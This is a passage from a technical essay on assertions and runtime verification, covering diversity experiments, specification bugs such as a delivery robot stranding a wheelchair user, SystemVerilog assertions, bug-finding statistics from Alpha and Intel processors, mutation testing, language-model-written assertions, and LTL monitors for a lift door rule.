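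If that explanation is right, the checks caught errors because of which parts of the program they covered, and their success is weak evidence that their authors had avoided the original programmers' misconceptions. The experiment is also evidence against keeping a check's author as ignorant of the code as possible, because checks based on the specification alone were generally less effective than the same checks combined with ones written after reading the program. Somebody who has never seen the code won't absorb its author's assumptions, but also won't know where it is likely to go wrong. The check's author and the programmer also depend on the same specification, and if it is ambiguous, they may well interpret it the same way.

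A much larger study, the doctoral thesis *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), found similarly mixed results. It used more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online programming contest with over 1,500 problems. Pairing a reliable program with a second, separately written one made undetected failures about 100 times less likely on average. That is a big gain, but far less than we would expect if the programs failed independently. If each fails on one input in 100,000, pairing them should then make undetected failures 100,000 times less likely.

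Run-time checks helped much less than a second program, and their benefit varied much more from case to case. Van der Meulen calls it "fairly random" whether a check matches the faults that programmers make. *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005) had found checks most effective in unreliable programs. The thesis revised this and found them just as effective in reliable ones, so programmers who remove their checks once a program seems correct lose a benefit. The contest programs were small, and the 2005 paper describes its checks as tests of a program's outputs, so the results may not carry over to internal checks in large systems. The comparison also leaves out effort, since a second program takes about as much work as the first, while a check may take one line.

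Trivial assertions leave little to misunderstand. Two engineers might well make the same mistake about when a lift should start to brake, but they are much less likely to both think it may travel with its doors open. In a bulletin, NASA similarly advises making backup software for spacecraft simple compared with the main flight software and different from it, especially in its requirements and testing. Different requirements matter because two programs that correctly follow the same wrong requirement will both do the wrong thing.

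### Failures that break no low-level rule

The four premises explain how a check can catch a forbidden state even when nobody foresaw its cause. Many serious failures never involve a state that anybody thought to forbid.

Some failures involve values that are wrong but legal. If a passenger presses 4 and the lift goes to floor 3, none of the four lift checks fails. A check can easily rule out a negative altitude, like the one the Schiaparelli Mars lander's computer calculated in 2016, but an altitude that is 200 metres too high looks ordinary. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025), a presentation by Foretellix's founder, describes a military targeting device that reset its GPS coordinates whenever somebody changed the battery. As a result, soldiers called in a fatal air strike on themselves. A check that the coordinates were a real place on Earth would have passed.

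Software can also fail by producing no output. Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, sorts historical aerospace failures partly by whether the software gave a wrong output or none, and by whether the problem was missing code. A check on an output value doesn't run if the output never arrives, and missing code can't contain an assertion.

Other failures occur without a faulty component. Nancy Leveson, who worked on the 1986 and 1990 experiments, has since argued that safety is a property of whole systems, and that accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. Hollander makes the same point about autonomous vehicles, where engineers can build a faulty system from perfect components if the components' designers expect different things of each other.

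Delivery robots provide a harmless example. Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, reports that a diner in Miami watched two of them block each other on the pavement until one backed out. Stopping for an obstacle is correct behavior for a delivery robot, and "stopped" is a legal state for both. A rule that no two robots may block each other for more than 30 seconds would detect the standoff. The rule is trivial but not low-level, because checking it requires information from both robots. Each robot could instead check how long it has been standing still, but that check would also fail whenever the robot waited for a slow crowd to pass.

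Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in computer processors, were a much more serious problem of this kind. They went unnoticed for about 20 years, although engineers often use mathematical proof to verify security. Affected processors still gave programs the right answers, so no assertion about those answers would have failed. But their caches, small stores of recently used data, made some operations faster than others, and an attacker could work out secret information by measuring the differences.

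Specification bugs are the hardest case for the argument, because the requirements leave out something people want. Hollander's main example is an incident at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019, which Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, described in CityLab (2019). As Ackerman crossed a busy four-lane street, a delivery robot sat motionless on the kerb ramp on the far side. It stayed there as the walk signal ended, and the traffic light turned green while Ackerman was still in the road. Ackerman escaped by forcing the wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp, at the risk of getting stuck halfway.

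The robot hadn't hit anyone, exceeded a speed limit or driven into traffic, so none of the obvious safety checks would have failed. Hollander suggests probably nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, gave a different explanation. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), a spokesman said that the robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and that a mapping error had put this one in the wrong place. If so, Starship did have a suitable requirement, and the robot broke it because of an ordinary fault in its data. An assertion that the robot never waits on a ramp would have missed the fault if it took the ramp's position from the same map. To catch it, the assertion would have needed another source, such as the robot's cameras.

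Wheelchair users also reported problems that a mapping error at one crossing doesn't explain. Heather Tomko, a research coordinator at the university, told The Pitt News that a robot in the middle of the pavement had been impossible to pass earlier the same day. Alisa Grishman, who founded a local access group, told TribLive that she got stuck behind a robot that idled on a kerb ramp for three changes of the lights. Ackerman doubted that a robot could wait anywhere to cross without causing the problem. Hollander's reading seems right about the robots' design in general, even if a wrong map caused the incident at that crossing.

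### Precursors and lessons from earlier bugs

Specification bugs look obvious once found, but Hollander argues that nobody can list them all in advance. Hollander proposes looking for signs of danger before any harm occurs, and generalising from each bug to others like it.

Vehicle testers already look for such precursors. One is a low time to collision, which is the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If the gap is 12 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, the vehicles will collide in 1.5 seconds unless one brakes or steers away. A tester who records only collisions learns nothing from a near miss. Foretellix uses the term "criticality coverage" for a measure of how close test runs come to a dangerous state, and testers can use it to direct later runs towards that state.

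Precursors are useful because they happen more often than accidents. Suppose a simulated robot hurts somebody in one run out of 100,000, but waits on a kerb ramp in one run out of 500. In 2,000 runs, there is a 2% chance of seeing an injury and a 98% chance of seeing a robot wait on a ramp.

A violated assertion is supposed to prove that there is a fault, but a precursor such as a low time to collision does not. A careful driver sometimes has a low time to collision because another driver swerves. Much of the checking of autonomous vehicles is therefore statistical. A team might investigate because near-collisions per kilometre have risen by 30% in a week, even if it could justify the vehicle's behaviour in each one. Such checks catch more kinds of failure than trivial assertions do, but somebody has to choose a threshold and deal with the false alarms.

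Pittsburgh also had a precursor earlier the same month, when a Starship robot blocked Grishman on a pavement, according to The Spoon, a food technology news site. Counting how often robots blocked pedestrians might have prompted a review before Ackerman was stranded in the road. But a team would have had to decide that obstruction was worth counting, and that idea was missing from the start.

Once a bug is found, engineers have to decide how widely to generalise from it. Starship corrected its map of the crossing and began reviewing the others, and Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that the university resumed testing after the company adjusted its software. A rule against waiting on kerb ramps would cover more cases than a corrected map. A rule that robots must always leave enough room for a wheelchair to pass would cover still more, including the robot that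 blocked Tomko in the middle of the pavement. Because this rule doesn't depend on why a robot is in the way, it would work against bad maps, flat batteries and faults that nobody has thought of yet.

Generalising a specification bug therefore produces an ordinary check. The check works well against new versions of a known problem, but somebody first has to recognise the problem. Hollander recommends simulations that combine many unusual conditions, which could reveal such a problem before anyone gets hurt. For instance, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine that was driving on the wrong side of the road and through a red light. A simulation that combined those conditions could have produced the same collision, and a basic collision check would have caught it. The Pittsburgh incident would have been harder to catch, because even a simulation with a wheelchair user at the right crossing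 would have passed every check if none of them tested whether that person could get off the road.

Even a good general rule can be too narrow. On 31 August 2026, several delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Their operator, Coco, said a deployment error had made them all change route at once as they left their station. Each robot alone might have left enough room for a wheelchair. To catch the blockage, a check would have had to measure the space left by all of them together.

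## Assertions in chip design and software, and what they have found

Chip designers have a strong reason to use assertions because their mistakes are expensive. A software company can send out a corrected program, but fixing a serious fault in a finished chip usually means manufacturing a new version. Each new version, or respin, adds millions of dollars to a project's cost and months to its schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*. Several chip companies have counted how many bugs each kind of check found, so the evidence is more detailed for chips than for most software.

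### How engineers write assertions for a chip

Engineers describe a chip in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, which looks rather like a programming language. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. A simulator can run the code long before anyone manufactures the chip.

In the university lecture *Assertion-Based Verification*, Foster (2020) describes two groups who write assertions. Verification engineers, who test the design, write high-level assertions from the requirements and include them in the test plan. Design engineers write low-level assertions, either in the RTL code or in a separate file attached to it. The test plan doesn't cover these, so a module may have a hundred low-level assertions or none, depending on its designer's habits.

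The most common notation is SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA). These three are about as trivial as assertions get:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n) $onehot(state));
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n) req && !gnt |=> req);
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n) full |-> !write);
```

The first part of each line tells the tool to check the rule at every clock tick except during a reset. In plain words, the rules are:

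- Exactly one bit of the controller's state is 1.
- If a unit has requested a shared resource and doesn't have it yet, it is still requesting it at the next tick.
- When the queue is full, nothing writes to it.

The arrow |-> means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true at the same tick. With |=>, the right side must be true one tick later.

Even rules this short involve decisions. The third rule would raise false alarms on queues that accept a new item while full if another unit removes one at the same tick. The second rule requires the unit to keep requesting, but does not require that the request is ever granted. A designer who also wants to require a grant has to choose a time limit, such as 16 ticks. A rule that the grant comes "eventually" is hard to test in simulation, because the grant might have come after the run ended.

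The basic operators of temporal logic are "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". *A Survey on Assertion-based Hardware Verification* (Witharana, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes temporal logic as the standard formal language for assertions. It also distinguishes immediate assertions, which the simulator checks when it reaches a particular line, from concurrent assertions, which run alongside the design. All three examples above are concurrent. An immediate assertion works much like an assertion in ordinary software.

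Two older notations, the Property Specification Language and the Open Verification Library, can state the same rules. Foster uses all three notations to write the rule that an arbiter never gives two grants at once, and each version takes one line. Before these notations existed, a designer could test for the error in the RTL code and print a message, but other tools couldn't easily use such a test.

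### Four uses for the same assertion

In simulation, an assertion checks only the behavior that the test triggers, which can be a small fraction of what the design can do. Foster gives the example of a circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a simulator trying a million per second would need about 585,000 years to get through them all.

A formal tool analyses the design mathematically, without needing test inputs, and looks for any sequence of inputs that leads from the starting state to a violation. Simulation follows one path, often a very long one, while a formal tool considers all paths together, one clock cycle at a time. The tool may prove that no inputs can break the assertion, or find a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that does. It may also run out of time or memory without reaching a conclusion. Even then, it may have shown that no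 violation can occur in, say, the first 50 cycles. Engineers call this a bounded proof.

Many proofs use induction. The tool shows that the assertion is true in the starting state, and that any step from a state where it is true leads to another such state. A true assertion can fail the second part. Suppose a 3-bit counter counts from 0 to 4 and starts again, and a designer asserts that it never reaches 7. The second part fails because state 6 satisfies the assertion and leads to 7, even though the counter never reaches 6. If the designer also asserts that the counter never exceeds 4, the tool can prove that by induction, and the first assertion follows. A trivial assertion can therefore help a formal tool prove other assertions even if it never fails.

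*Every Cloud*, by Hsieh, Li and Eslinger, describes a bug that simulation had missed and a formal tool found in a controller for DDR3 memory, which stores data in banks of rows. After a write, the controller has to wait at least 11 clock cycles before it sends the same bank a "precharge" command, which closes the row, but in the finished chip it sometimes waited only 7.

The team had tested the design thoroughly with random inputs, but the bug occurred only with an unusual sequence of commands. The controller had to write to four different banks in succession and then receive a write to a fifth while its command queue was empty. The next command had to go to one of the first four banks, but to a different row.

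The engineers wrote one short assertion, that no precharge goes to the same bank for 11 cycles after a write, and let the tool choose the write and the bank. The first run stalled 22 cycles into the design. Reaching a write took 13 to 16 cycles, so 22 cycles were too few to see a violation. The engineers then split the search in two. The tool first found an 8-cycle path to the earliest "activate" command, which opens a row. Starting from there, it found the violation 30 cycles later. The whole process took less than an hour.

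The 11-cycle rule came from the specification, so the team could have written this assertion before manufacturing the chip. They had lacked an input that violated it, which a formal tool finds by itself. This search was easier than usual because the engineers knew that a violation existed and so had good reason to continue after the inconclusive run. They later used the same approach to check two bug fixes on the faulty block alone, and got a full proof for one and a bounded proof for the other.

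Assertions can also run on an emulator, reprogrammable hardware that imitates the chip and runs much faster than a simulator. Engineers use emulators for long tests such as starting an operating system. To run on an emulator, an assertion must also be turned into a circuit, which works better for simple conditions than for complicated ones.

Designers can also build assertions into the finished chip to help find faults in the laboratory or after sale. Witharana and colleagues note that including every assertion would catch the most faults but could exceed the chip's size, power or speed limits, so designers have to choose a subset.

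*Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware* (Butka, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends using assertions in all hardware designs for aircraft and formally verifying them. Butka considers assertions especially useful at the boundaries of modules bought from other companies, because an engineer can check what goes in and out without knowing how the module works. The report advises the agency but is not agency policy.

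### Bugs found in the Alpha 21164

The most detailed early figures come from Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha 21164 processor. Kantrowitz and Noack's 1996 paper *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?* describes how their team tested it, mostly with six programs that generated random instructions, five of which focused on particular sections of the chip.

Random tests don't come with expected answers, so the team also ran each test on a simpler model of the processor and compared the results. This reference model, written in C, was more than 100 times as fast as the detailed design. It had few bugs because it left out the caches, the pipeline and everything else that doesn't change a program's results. Because a long test could overwrite a wrong value before the test ended, the team also compared register contents, memory and the order of instructions during the run.

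The team also added assertions to the design. Simple ones checked that a controller never entered an illegal state, or that a selector switch never chose an unused input. Others checked that signals followed the complicated rules of the system bus, which connects the processor to memory and other devices. Most slowed the simulation only slightly. The team moved the most demanding ones to a separate program that read a trace of the signals after the run. Checks that depended on earlier or later events were also easier to write in that program.

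Assertion checkers detected 34% of the bugs the team found, more than any other method. Cache coherency checkers, a special kind of assertion, found another 9%. The system had three levels of cache, each supposed to hold only data that the next level also held, and these checkers tested rules like this one at regular intervals. Comparisons with the reference model found 25% in total, and tests that checked their own answers found 11%. The remaining 21% included simulations that hung and errors that someone noticed in the output.

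The team counted how often each command reached a cache block in each possible state, mainly to see what their tests had covered. Most of the permitted combinations had occurred more than 100 times. One that should never have occurred, a "set shared" command to a block already marked as shared, had occurred four times. The team investigated and found a design bug. The command itself probably did little harm, since the block was already marked as shared, so checking the cache's contents might not have revealed a problem.

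Assertions also caught bugs for people who were testing something else, because everybody on the team ran the same design with all its checkers. Kantrowitz and Noack write that this happened "many times", but give no number. A violation stopped the simulation immediately, close to the fault, which made debugging much easier.

The percentages don't show how many bugs the team would have missed without assertions. A violation stopped the run, so bugs that a comparison at the end would also have caught were counted as found by assertions. The 34% also includes bugs found by the bus checkers, which took real effort to write, so the share due to trivial assertions must be lower. The figures come from a single project, whose reference model was deliberately simple and left more bugs for other checks to find.

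Several bugs got past all the checks and appeared only in the first prototype chips, although Digital corrected them before selling any chips. Three were in unrelated shortcuts that let data skip part of its normal route under very specific timing conditions. One of these occurred only with a particular cache setting and three particular cache speeds. The tests hadn't covered such combinations well enough. Another bug made the timing of the external cache wrong by one cycle. The team had written an assertion to catch this error, but the assertion didn't work.

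### Later processors

Foster's lecture includes similar figures, originally from a 1998 paper by Taylor and colleagues, for the next processor in the series, the Alpha 21264.

| What revealed the bug | Alpha 21164 | Alpha 21264 |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion checkers | 34% | 25% |
| Cache coherency checkers | 9% | 3% |
| Comparison with a reference model | 25% | 44% |
| Self-checking tests | 11% | 5% |
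| Simulation hung or made no progress | 6% | 15% |
| Somebody reading the output | 7% | 6% |
| Other | 8% | 2% |

On the newer chip, comparison with a reference model found far more bugs than assertions did. It is unclear from the figures whether the assertions were weaker, the comparisons were better or the bugs were different.

The share of bugs found by assertions varies even more in other projects. Foster reports that assertions found 17% of the bugs in one part of Cyrix's M3 processor project and 50% in another. On a Hewlett-Packard server chip project, more than 4,000 assertions found 85% of the bugs. Companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and Foster co-wrote the Hewlett-Packard paper, so 85% probably isn't typical.

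Engineers at Sun Microsystems wrote 3,912 different low-level assertions for a 2008 processor, 36% of the total. A chip contains many copies of its smaller modules, and each copy includes the module's assertions, so the whole design had 132,773 low-level checks, 68% of all its checks. On average, each low-level assertion appeared 34 times, while each high-level one appeared about 10 times.

Assertions can also be wrong. On Intel's Pentium 4, incorrect assertions accounted for 2.8% of the bugs, about the same share as mistakes in the design concept, compared with 12.7% for careless slips. An incorrect assertion that fails on a working design wastes an engineer's time, but somebody will notice it. One that never fails, like the broken timing check on the Alpha 21164, can go unnoticed until the fault it was meant to catch appears.

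In *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias*, Gluska reports similar trouble with a later Intel laptop processor. Some checkers were missing, incomplete or inaccurate. In the last six months before the design went to the factory, the team found 360 bugs, 36 of them only after improving the checkers or the test environments around them. A small group also used formal tools to prove properties in a few areas and found several dozen bugs, 10 of which would probably have reached the finished chip. On the Pentium 4, formal verification found about 100 logic bugs.

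### Assertions and faults in software

Researchers have mostly studied whether software with more assertions has fewer faults. In *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006) examined two Microsoft components whose developers had used assertions systematically. Files with more assertions per line had significantly fewer faults per line. Assertions had also found a large share of the faults in the components' bug database.

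Two later studies used public code from GitHub. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) found that C and C++ functions with assertions had significantly fewer defects. *Revisiting Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Kochhar and Lo, 2017) partly repeated the study on 185 Java projects and found a statistically significant but small relationship between assertions and defects.

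None of this proves that assertions reduce faults. Suppose that, per thousand lines, experienced programmers write 20 assertions and leave 3 faults, while beginners write 5 assertions and leave 8 faults. Files with more assertions will then have fewer faults even if no assertion ever catches one. Kochhar and Lo similarly found that programmers who added assertions to a method tended to know it better, and to have written more of it, than those who didn't.

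Other effects work in the opposite direction and could hide a real benefit. Programmers often add an assertion just after fixing a bug, so the code with the most bugs may end up with the most assertions. An assertion can also expose a fault that nobody would otherwise have recorded, which raises the file's fault count. Dividing both counts by file length also tends to produce a positive correlation, because a shorter file with the same counts has a higher density of both assertions and faults. The Microsoft study found a negative correlation, so this bias can't explain its result.

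To measure the effect properly, researchers would need something like an experiment, such as leaving assertions out of a random half of new modules and counting the faults that reach users. Without one, records of the bugs that assertions caught are better evidence than correlations. The 90 or so bugs that a single array check found in Firefox were real, although other tests might have caught some of them.

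Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, use assertions heavily in flight software. *Assertive Testing* (Holzmann, 2015), a column Holzmann wrote while working at JPL, suggests that assertions should make up one to two per cent of all code, which is JPL's rule for its most critical software. Holzmann's ten rules for safety-critical code, published in 2006, set a minimum average of two assertions per function, excluding any that a tool could show would never fail.

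Most of the assertions Holzmann recommends are trivial. Before every division, a programmer should check that the divisor isn't zero or very close to it, and before using a pointer, that it won't cause a crash. Checks on the values that enter and leave a function are useful too. Every loop should have an assertion that limits how many times it can repeat. Programmers often don't know the right limit, so Holzmann suggests multiplying their most generous guess by a thousand or more. If a list should never have more than 500 items, the limit could be 500,000. The exact number hardly matters, because the check is meant to catch a loop that would never end, such as one where the last item in a list accidentally points back to the first.

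Holzmann also advises leaving assertions on in released software, as JPL does during flights to Mars and Microsoft does in Office. Holzmann argues that a program without time for a few extra comparisons is running too close to its limits and needs rewriting. Firefox, by contrast, runs some of its most productive assertions only in test versions.

The column gives no evidence that a density of one to two per cent is better than half a per cent or five. A target also specifies how many assertions to write but not which ones, and programmers can easily meet it with assertions that will never catch anything.

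### Testing the assertions themselves

If an assertion never fails, the design may be correct or the assertion may be useless. Engineers have two main ways to tell which.

Engineers look for vacuous passes, where an assertion passes without checking anything. The rule "when the queue is full, nothing writes to it" passes automatically at every tick when the queue isn't full, so if no test ever fills the queue, the rule is never tested. To catch this, engineers have the tool count how often the condition "the queue is full" is true. The way the rule is written matters, because the logically equivalent "a write and a full queue never occur together" has no separate condition for the tool to count.

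*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) reported from experience at IBM that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first formal runs on a new design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the design's environment.

The team testing the Alpha 21164 processor found gaps in its random tests by counting events. Other parts of the system could acknowledge a command from the processor after varying delays, and the tests were meant to try every delay. The team counted hundreds of acknowledgements after three to seven clock cycles but none after one. Any assertion about one-cycle acknowledgements would have passed without checking anything, so the team changed the test settings to produce some. According to Kantrowitz and Noack, changes like this usually uncovered more bugs.

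The other method is fault seeding, also called mutation testing. An engineer deliberately makes a small mistake in a copy of the design, runs the tests and sees whether any assertion fails. They repeat this with many mistakes and examine the ones that no assertion caught.

Suppose a queue has room for eight items, and other units stop writing when its "full" signal is on. An assertion checks that nothing writes to the queue while the signal is on. If the engineer makes one of the units ignore the signal, the assertion fails as soon as that unit writes to a full queue. If the engineer instead changes the queue so that the signal comes on at nine items, a unit writes a ninth item and destroys the first. The assertion still passes because it relies on the same faulty signal as the design, and the signal was off at the time. To catch this mistake, the engineer could add an assertion that keeps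 its own count of items in and out, and requires that the difference never exceeds eight.

If the engineer then makes the queue return two items in the wrong order, both assertions pass. Rules about how full the queue is can't detect this error, so the engineer has to compare the data going in with the data coming out.

Fault seeding could have exposed the broken check on the Alpha 21164. If the team had delayed the external cache by one cycle in a copy of the design, the assertion should have failed. When it didn't, they would have known that the check was broken.

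Tracking which lines of code the tests run isn't a substitute for assertions. Foster cites a 1996 study in which tests ran every line of a design, but errors would have been visible at the outputs for only 70% of those lines.

Fault seeding takes a lot of computing, because each fault needs its own test runs. Running an hour of tests for each of a thousand faults would take about six weeks on one machine. Some of the changes that nothing catches will be harmless, such as choosing a different item to start a sort, and somebody has to work out which ones. Seeded faults are usually small changes to existing code, so they are a poor test of how well assertions detect a missing feature or a misunderstood requirement.

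### How widely engineers use assertions

Siemens, which sells verification tools, regularly surveys chip engineers with Wilson Research Group. Siemens reported that the share of projects using assertions in simulation rose from 37% in 2007 to 72% in 2010, though the 2007 figure comes from a different research firm. In 2020 the share was more than 75% for custom chips and almost half for FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reprogram after manufacture, according to Witharana and colleagues. In the 2022 survey, the figures were almost 70% and just over 40%, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Use of assertions for custom chips has therefore changed little since 2010. Only about half of the projects with assertions also checked them with a formal tool.

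Results have become much worse over the same period. Historically, about 30% of custom chip projects needed no respin, according to Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2022). Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the share was 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026. Siemens also found that 98% of engineers working on FPGAs had let at least one significant bug reach production, up from 84% in 2022.

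The 2026 survey had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on custom chips, so 5% is only about 16 people. An unusually large number of participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that it has recruited participants differently since 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. The fall from 2024 to 2026 is more convincing, because both surveys recruited people the same way.

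The survey doesn't identify a cause, but a drop in assertion use seems an unlikely one. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more failures now come from interactions between hardware, software, power and security. Low-level assertions are worst at catching these failures, which can occur even when every formal property passes.

The Semiconductor Engineering article is more optimistic about formal methods, and argues that engineers could have avoided all respins due to functional bugs by using formal verification early and correctly. Its author works for a company that sells formal verification services. The claim also depends on somebody writing the right properties, since a formal tool can prove only the properties it is given.

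### Assertions written by language models

Writing assertions by hand takes time, but language models can now produce hundreds in minutes. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of survey participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9% describe it as broadly integrated into their work. The most common uses are finding the causes of bugs, generating tests and analysing what the tests cover.

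In *Are LLMs Ready for Practical Adoption for Assertion Generation?*, Pulavarthi and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models the source code of hardware designs and asked for assertions. A considerable fraction of the assertions broke the rules of the assertion language or were false for the design. Further training on assertions reduced both kinds of error considerably. Published tests like this one date quickly. Its general-purpose models were far weaker than those available in late 2026, so its error rates don't apply to current models.

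Existing tools can detect many of these errors automatically. A compiler rejects an assertion with faulty syntax, and a formal tool can often find a counterexample to a false one. Vacuity checks and seeded faults can then eliminate assertions that are true but useless. An engineer still has to examine each counterexample, because the mistake may be in the design rather than the assertion. If a model writes 500 assertions and 100 fail, finding the three failures caused by design bugs could take longer than writing 20 good assertions by hand.

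A mistake is harder to detect when the assertion shares it with the design. A model that reads the code for the faulty queue, where the "full" signal comes on at nine items instead of eight, may assert that the signal is on exactly when the queue holds nine items. The formal tool will prove this, because it is true of the faulty design, and the assertion will fail when somebody fixes the bug. A model that works from the written specification is less likely to copy the error, if the specification gives the size of the queue.

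## Monitors that check a sequence of events at run time

Most of the chip assertions above compare values at one clock tick or at two neighbouring ones. Other rules, such as "the lift must not move until the doors have reported closed since the last stop", depend on much earlier events. Checking this rule requires storing whether a report has arrived since the last stop. In runtime verification, engineers write such rules in a formal language, use software to turn each rule into a monitor, and run the monitor alongside the system.

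Weiss and colleagues place runtime verification between testing and proof. Like a simulation and unlike a proof, a monitor checks only the current run. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes this as giving up completeness to gain applicability, since proof methods often can't handle large systems.

Unlike most tests, a monitor can keep running after the system goes into service. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) notes that engineers can use the same rule in simulations, flight tests and normal operation. Running the monitor in service helps with faults that rarely appear in testing. Weiss and colleagues cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, in which 61.4% appeared reliably under fixed conditions, but 36.5% depended on conditions so complicated that the faults seemed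 random.

### A monitor for one lift rule

If the lock contact sticks at "locked", the simpler check, that the doors are closed while the lift is moving, always passes. The rule with memory can catch the stuck contact if the doors send a report only when the contact changes to "locked". No new report arrives after the next stop, so the next start breaks the rule.

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines "and", "or", "not" and "if" with the same four temporal operators that chip designers use:

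- **Next** *p*: *p* is true at the next step.
- **Always** *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step.
- **Eventually** *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step.
- *p* **until** *q*: *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that.

A first attempt at the lift rule might be "always: if the lift stops, then it does not start until the doors report closed". In LTL this is slightly wrong. "Until" requires the doors to close at some point, so a lift that parked for good with its doors open would break the rule without ever moving. The correct version is

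always (stop → ((not start until closed) or always not start)).

The monitor for this rule needs only three states. It starts in "waiting", as if the lift had just stopped, and each event moves it to the state shown in the table.

| Current state | Doors report closed | Lift starts | Lift stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Ready | Violated | Waiting |
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Waiting |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

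On the good trace *stop, closed, start, stop, closed, start*, the monitor goes through "waiting", "ready", "ready", "waiting", "ready" and "ready". On the bad trace *stop, closed, start, stop, start*, it is in "waiting" when the lift starts for the second time, so it moves to "violated". The monitor needs only two bits to store its state, however long the lift runs.

The rule still misses the case where the doors close and then reopen for a late passenger. The lift can then set off with its doors open while the monitor stays in "ready", because a closed report did arrive after the last stop. The simpler door check would catch this. An engineer could fix the rule by adding a fourth event, "doors open", that moves the monitor from "ready" back to "waiting".

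### What a finite run can settle

An LTL rule is true or false of a run that goes on forever, but a monitor has only the part that has happened so far. Monitors therefore commonly use three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise. The lift monitor can never report "satisfied", because the lift could still break the rule later. A monitor for the rule "the lift eventually reaches the top floor" can report "satisfied" but never "violated".

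The lift rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A finite part of a run is enough to prove any violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite part of a run can violate it.

A monitor can neither confirm nor refute the liveness property "every request is eventually answered", so its verdict is always "not yet known". Any finite trace, however many requests are unanswered, can continue in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it. The run satisfies it if all outstanding requests are answered and no new ones are made, and violates it if a new request is never answered.

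By one common definition, a property is monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation leads to a final verdict. The lift rule meets this definition, but the request rule does not. Researchers also use other definitions, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for comparing them.

As with requests on a chip, a deadline such as 60 seconds makes the request rule checkable, because no later event can undo a missed deadline. However, *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) warns that deadlines can require unlimited memory. If requests can arrive at any rate and each needs its own answer, the monitor may have to store any number of arrival times. A lift monitor needs only one timer per button, because the number of buttons is fixed and pressing a lit button again changes nothing.

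RTLola, the monitoring language that Schwenger describes, accepts only rules that need a fixed amount of memory, which makes some rules less exact. For example, to check that a barometer gives 9 to 11 readings a second, the monitor counts the readings once a second, at fixed moments. If 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, then 7 and 3 in the two halves of the next, both counts are 10 and the rule passes, although 14 readings arrived between the middle of the first second and the middle of the next.

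The monitoring tool R2U2 uses a version of LTL in which every operator has a finite time limit. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* that these limits let engineers calculate in advance how long each verdict could take and how much memory the monitor needs. If a condition must hold now and for the next three steps, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the condition fails but must wait three steps to confirm success. Delays add up when one operator contains another. For example, checking that "for the next three steps, a signal always arrives within five steps" can take eight steps, or 40 seconds if the monitor runs every five seconds.

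### Margins for measured quantities

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to measured quantities, and a check written in it can return a margin as well as a verdict. If a lift must never exceed 2 m/s, the margin at each sample is the limit minus the speed, 2 − *v*(*t*). Speeds of 0.5 m/s and 1.99 m/s both pass, but with margins of 1.5 m/s and 0.01 m/s. The margin of an "always" rule is the smallest of any sample, because one bad sample breaks the rule, while an "eventually" rule takes the largest because one good sample is enough to satisfy it.

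With a limit of 2.0 m/s, samples of 1.2, 1.7 and 1.9 m/s have margins of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 m/s. The margin of the whole rule is the smallest of these, 0.1 m/s. A further sample of 2.3 m/s would reduce it to −0.3 m/s, and a negative margin means the rule is violated. If two rules are joined by "and", the combined rule has the smaller of their margins, and if they are joined by "or", it has the larger.

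Margins let testers rank runs that all pass. Testers can then vary the inputs of the run with the smallest margin to see whether the margin becomes negative, much as vehicle testers look for a low time to collision. To compare margins of different quantities, such as a speed margin of 0.1 m/s and a door gap margin of 5 millimetres, testers need to put them on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its limit.

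A positive margin also describes only the samples. If the samples are one second apart and the lift can speed up or brake at 1 m/s², its speed could have risen from 1.7 to 2.3 m/s and fallen to 1.9 m/s between two samples.

### Getting events to the monitor

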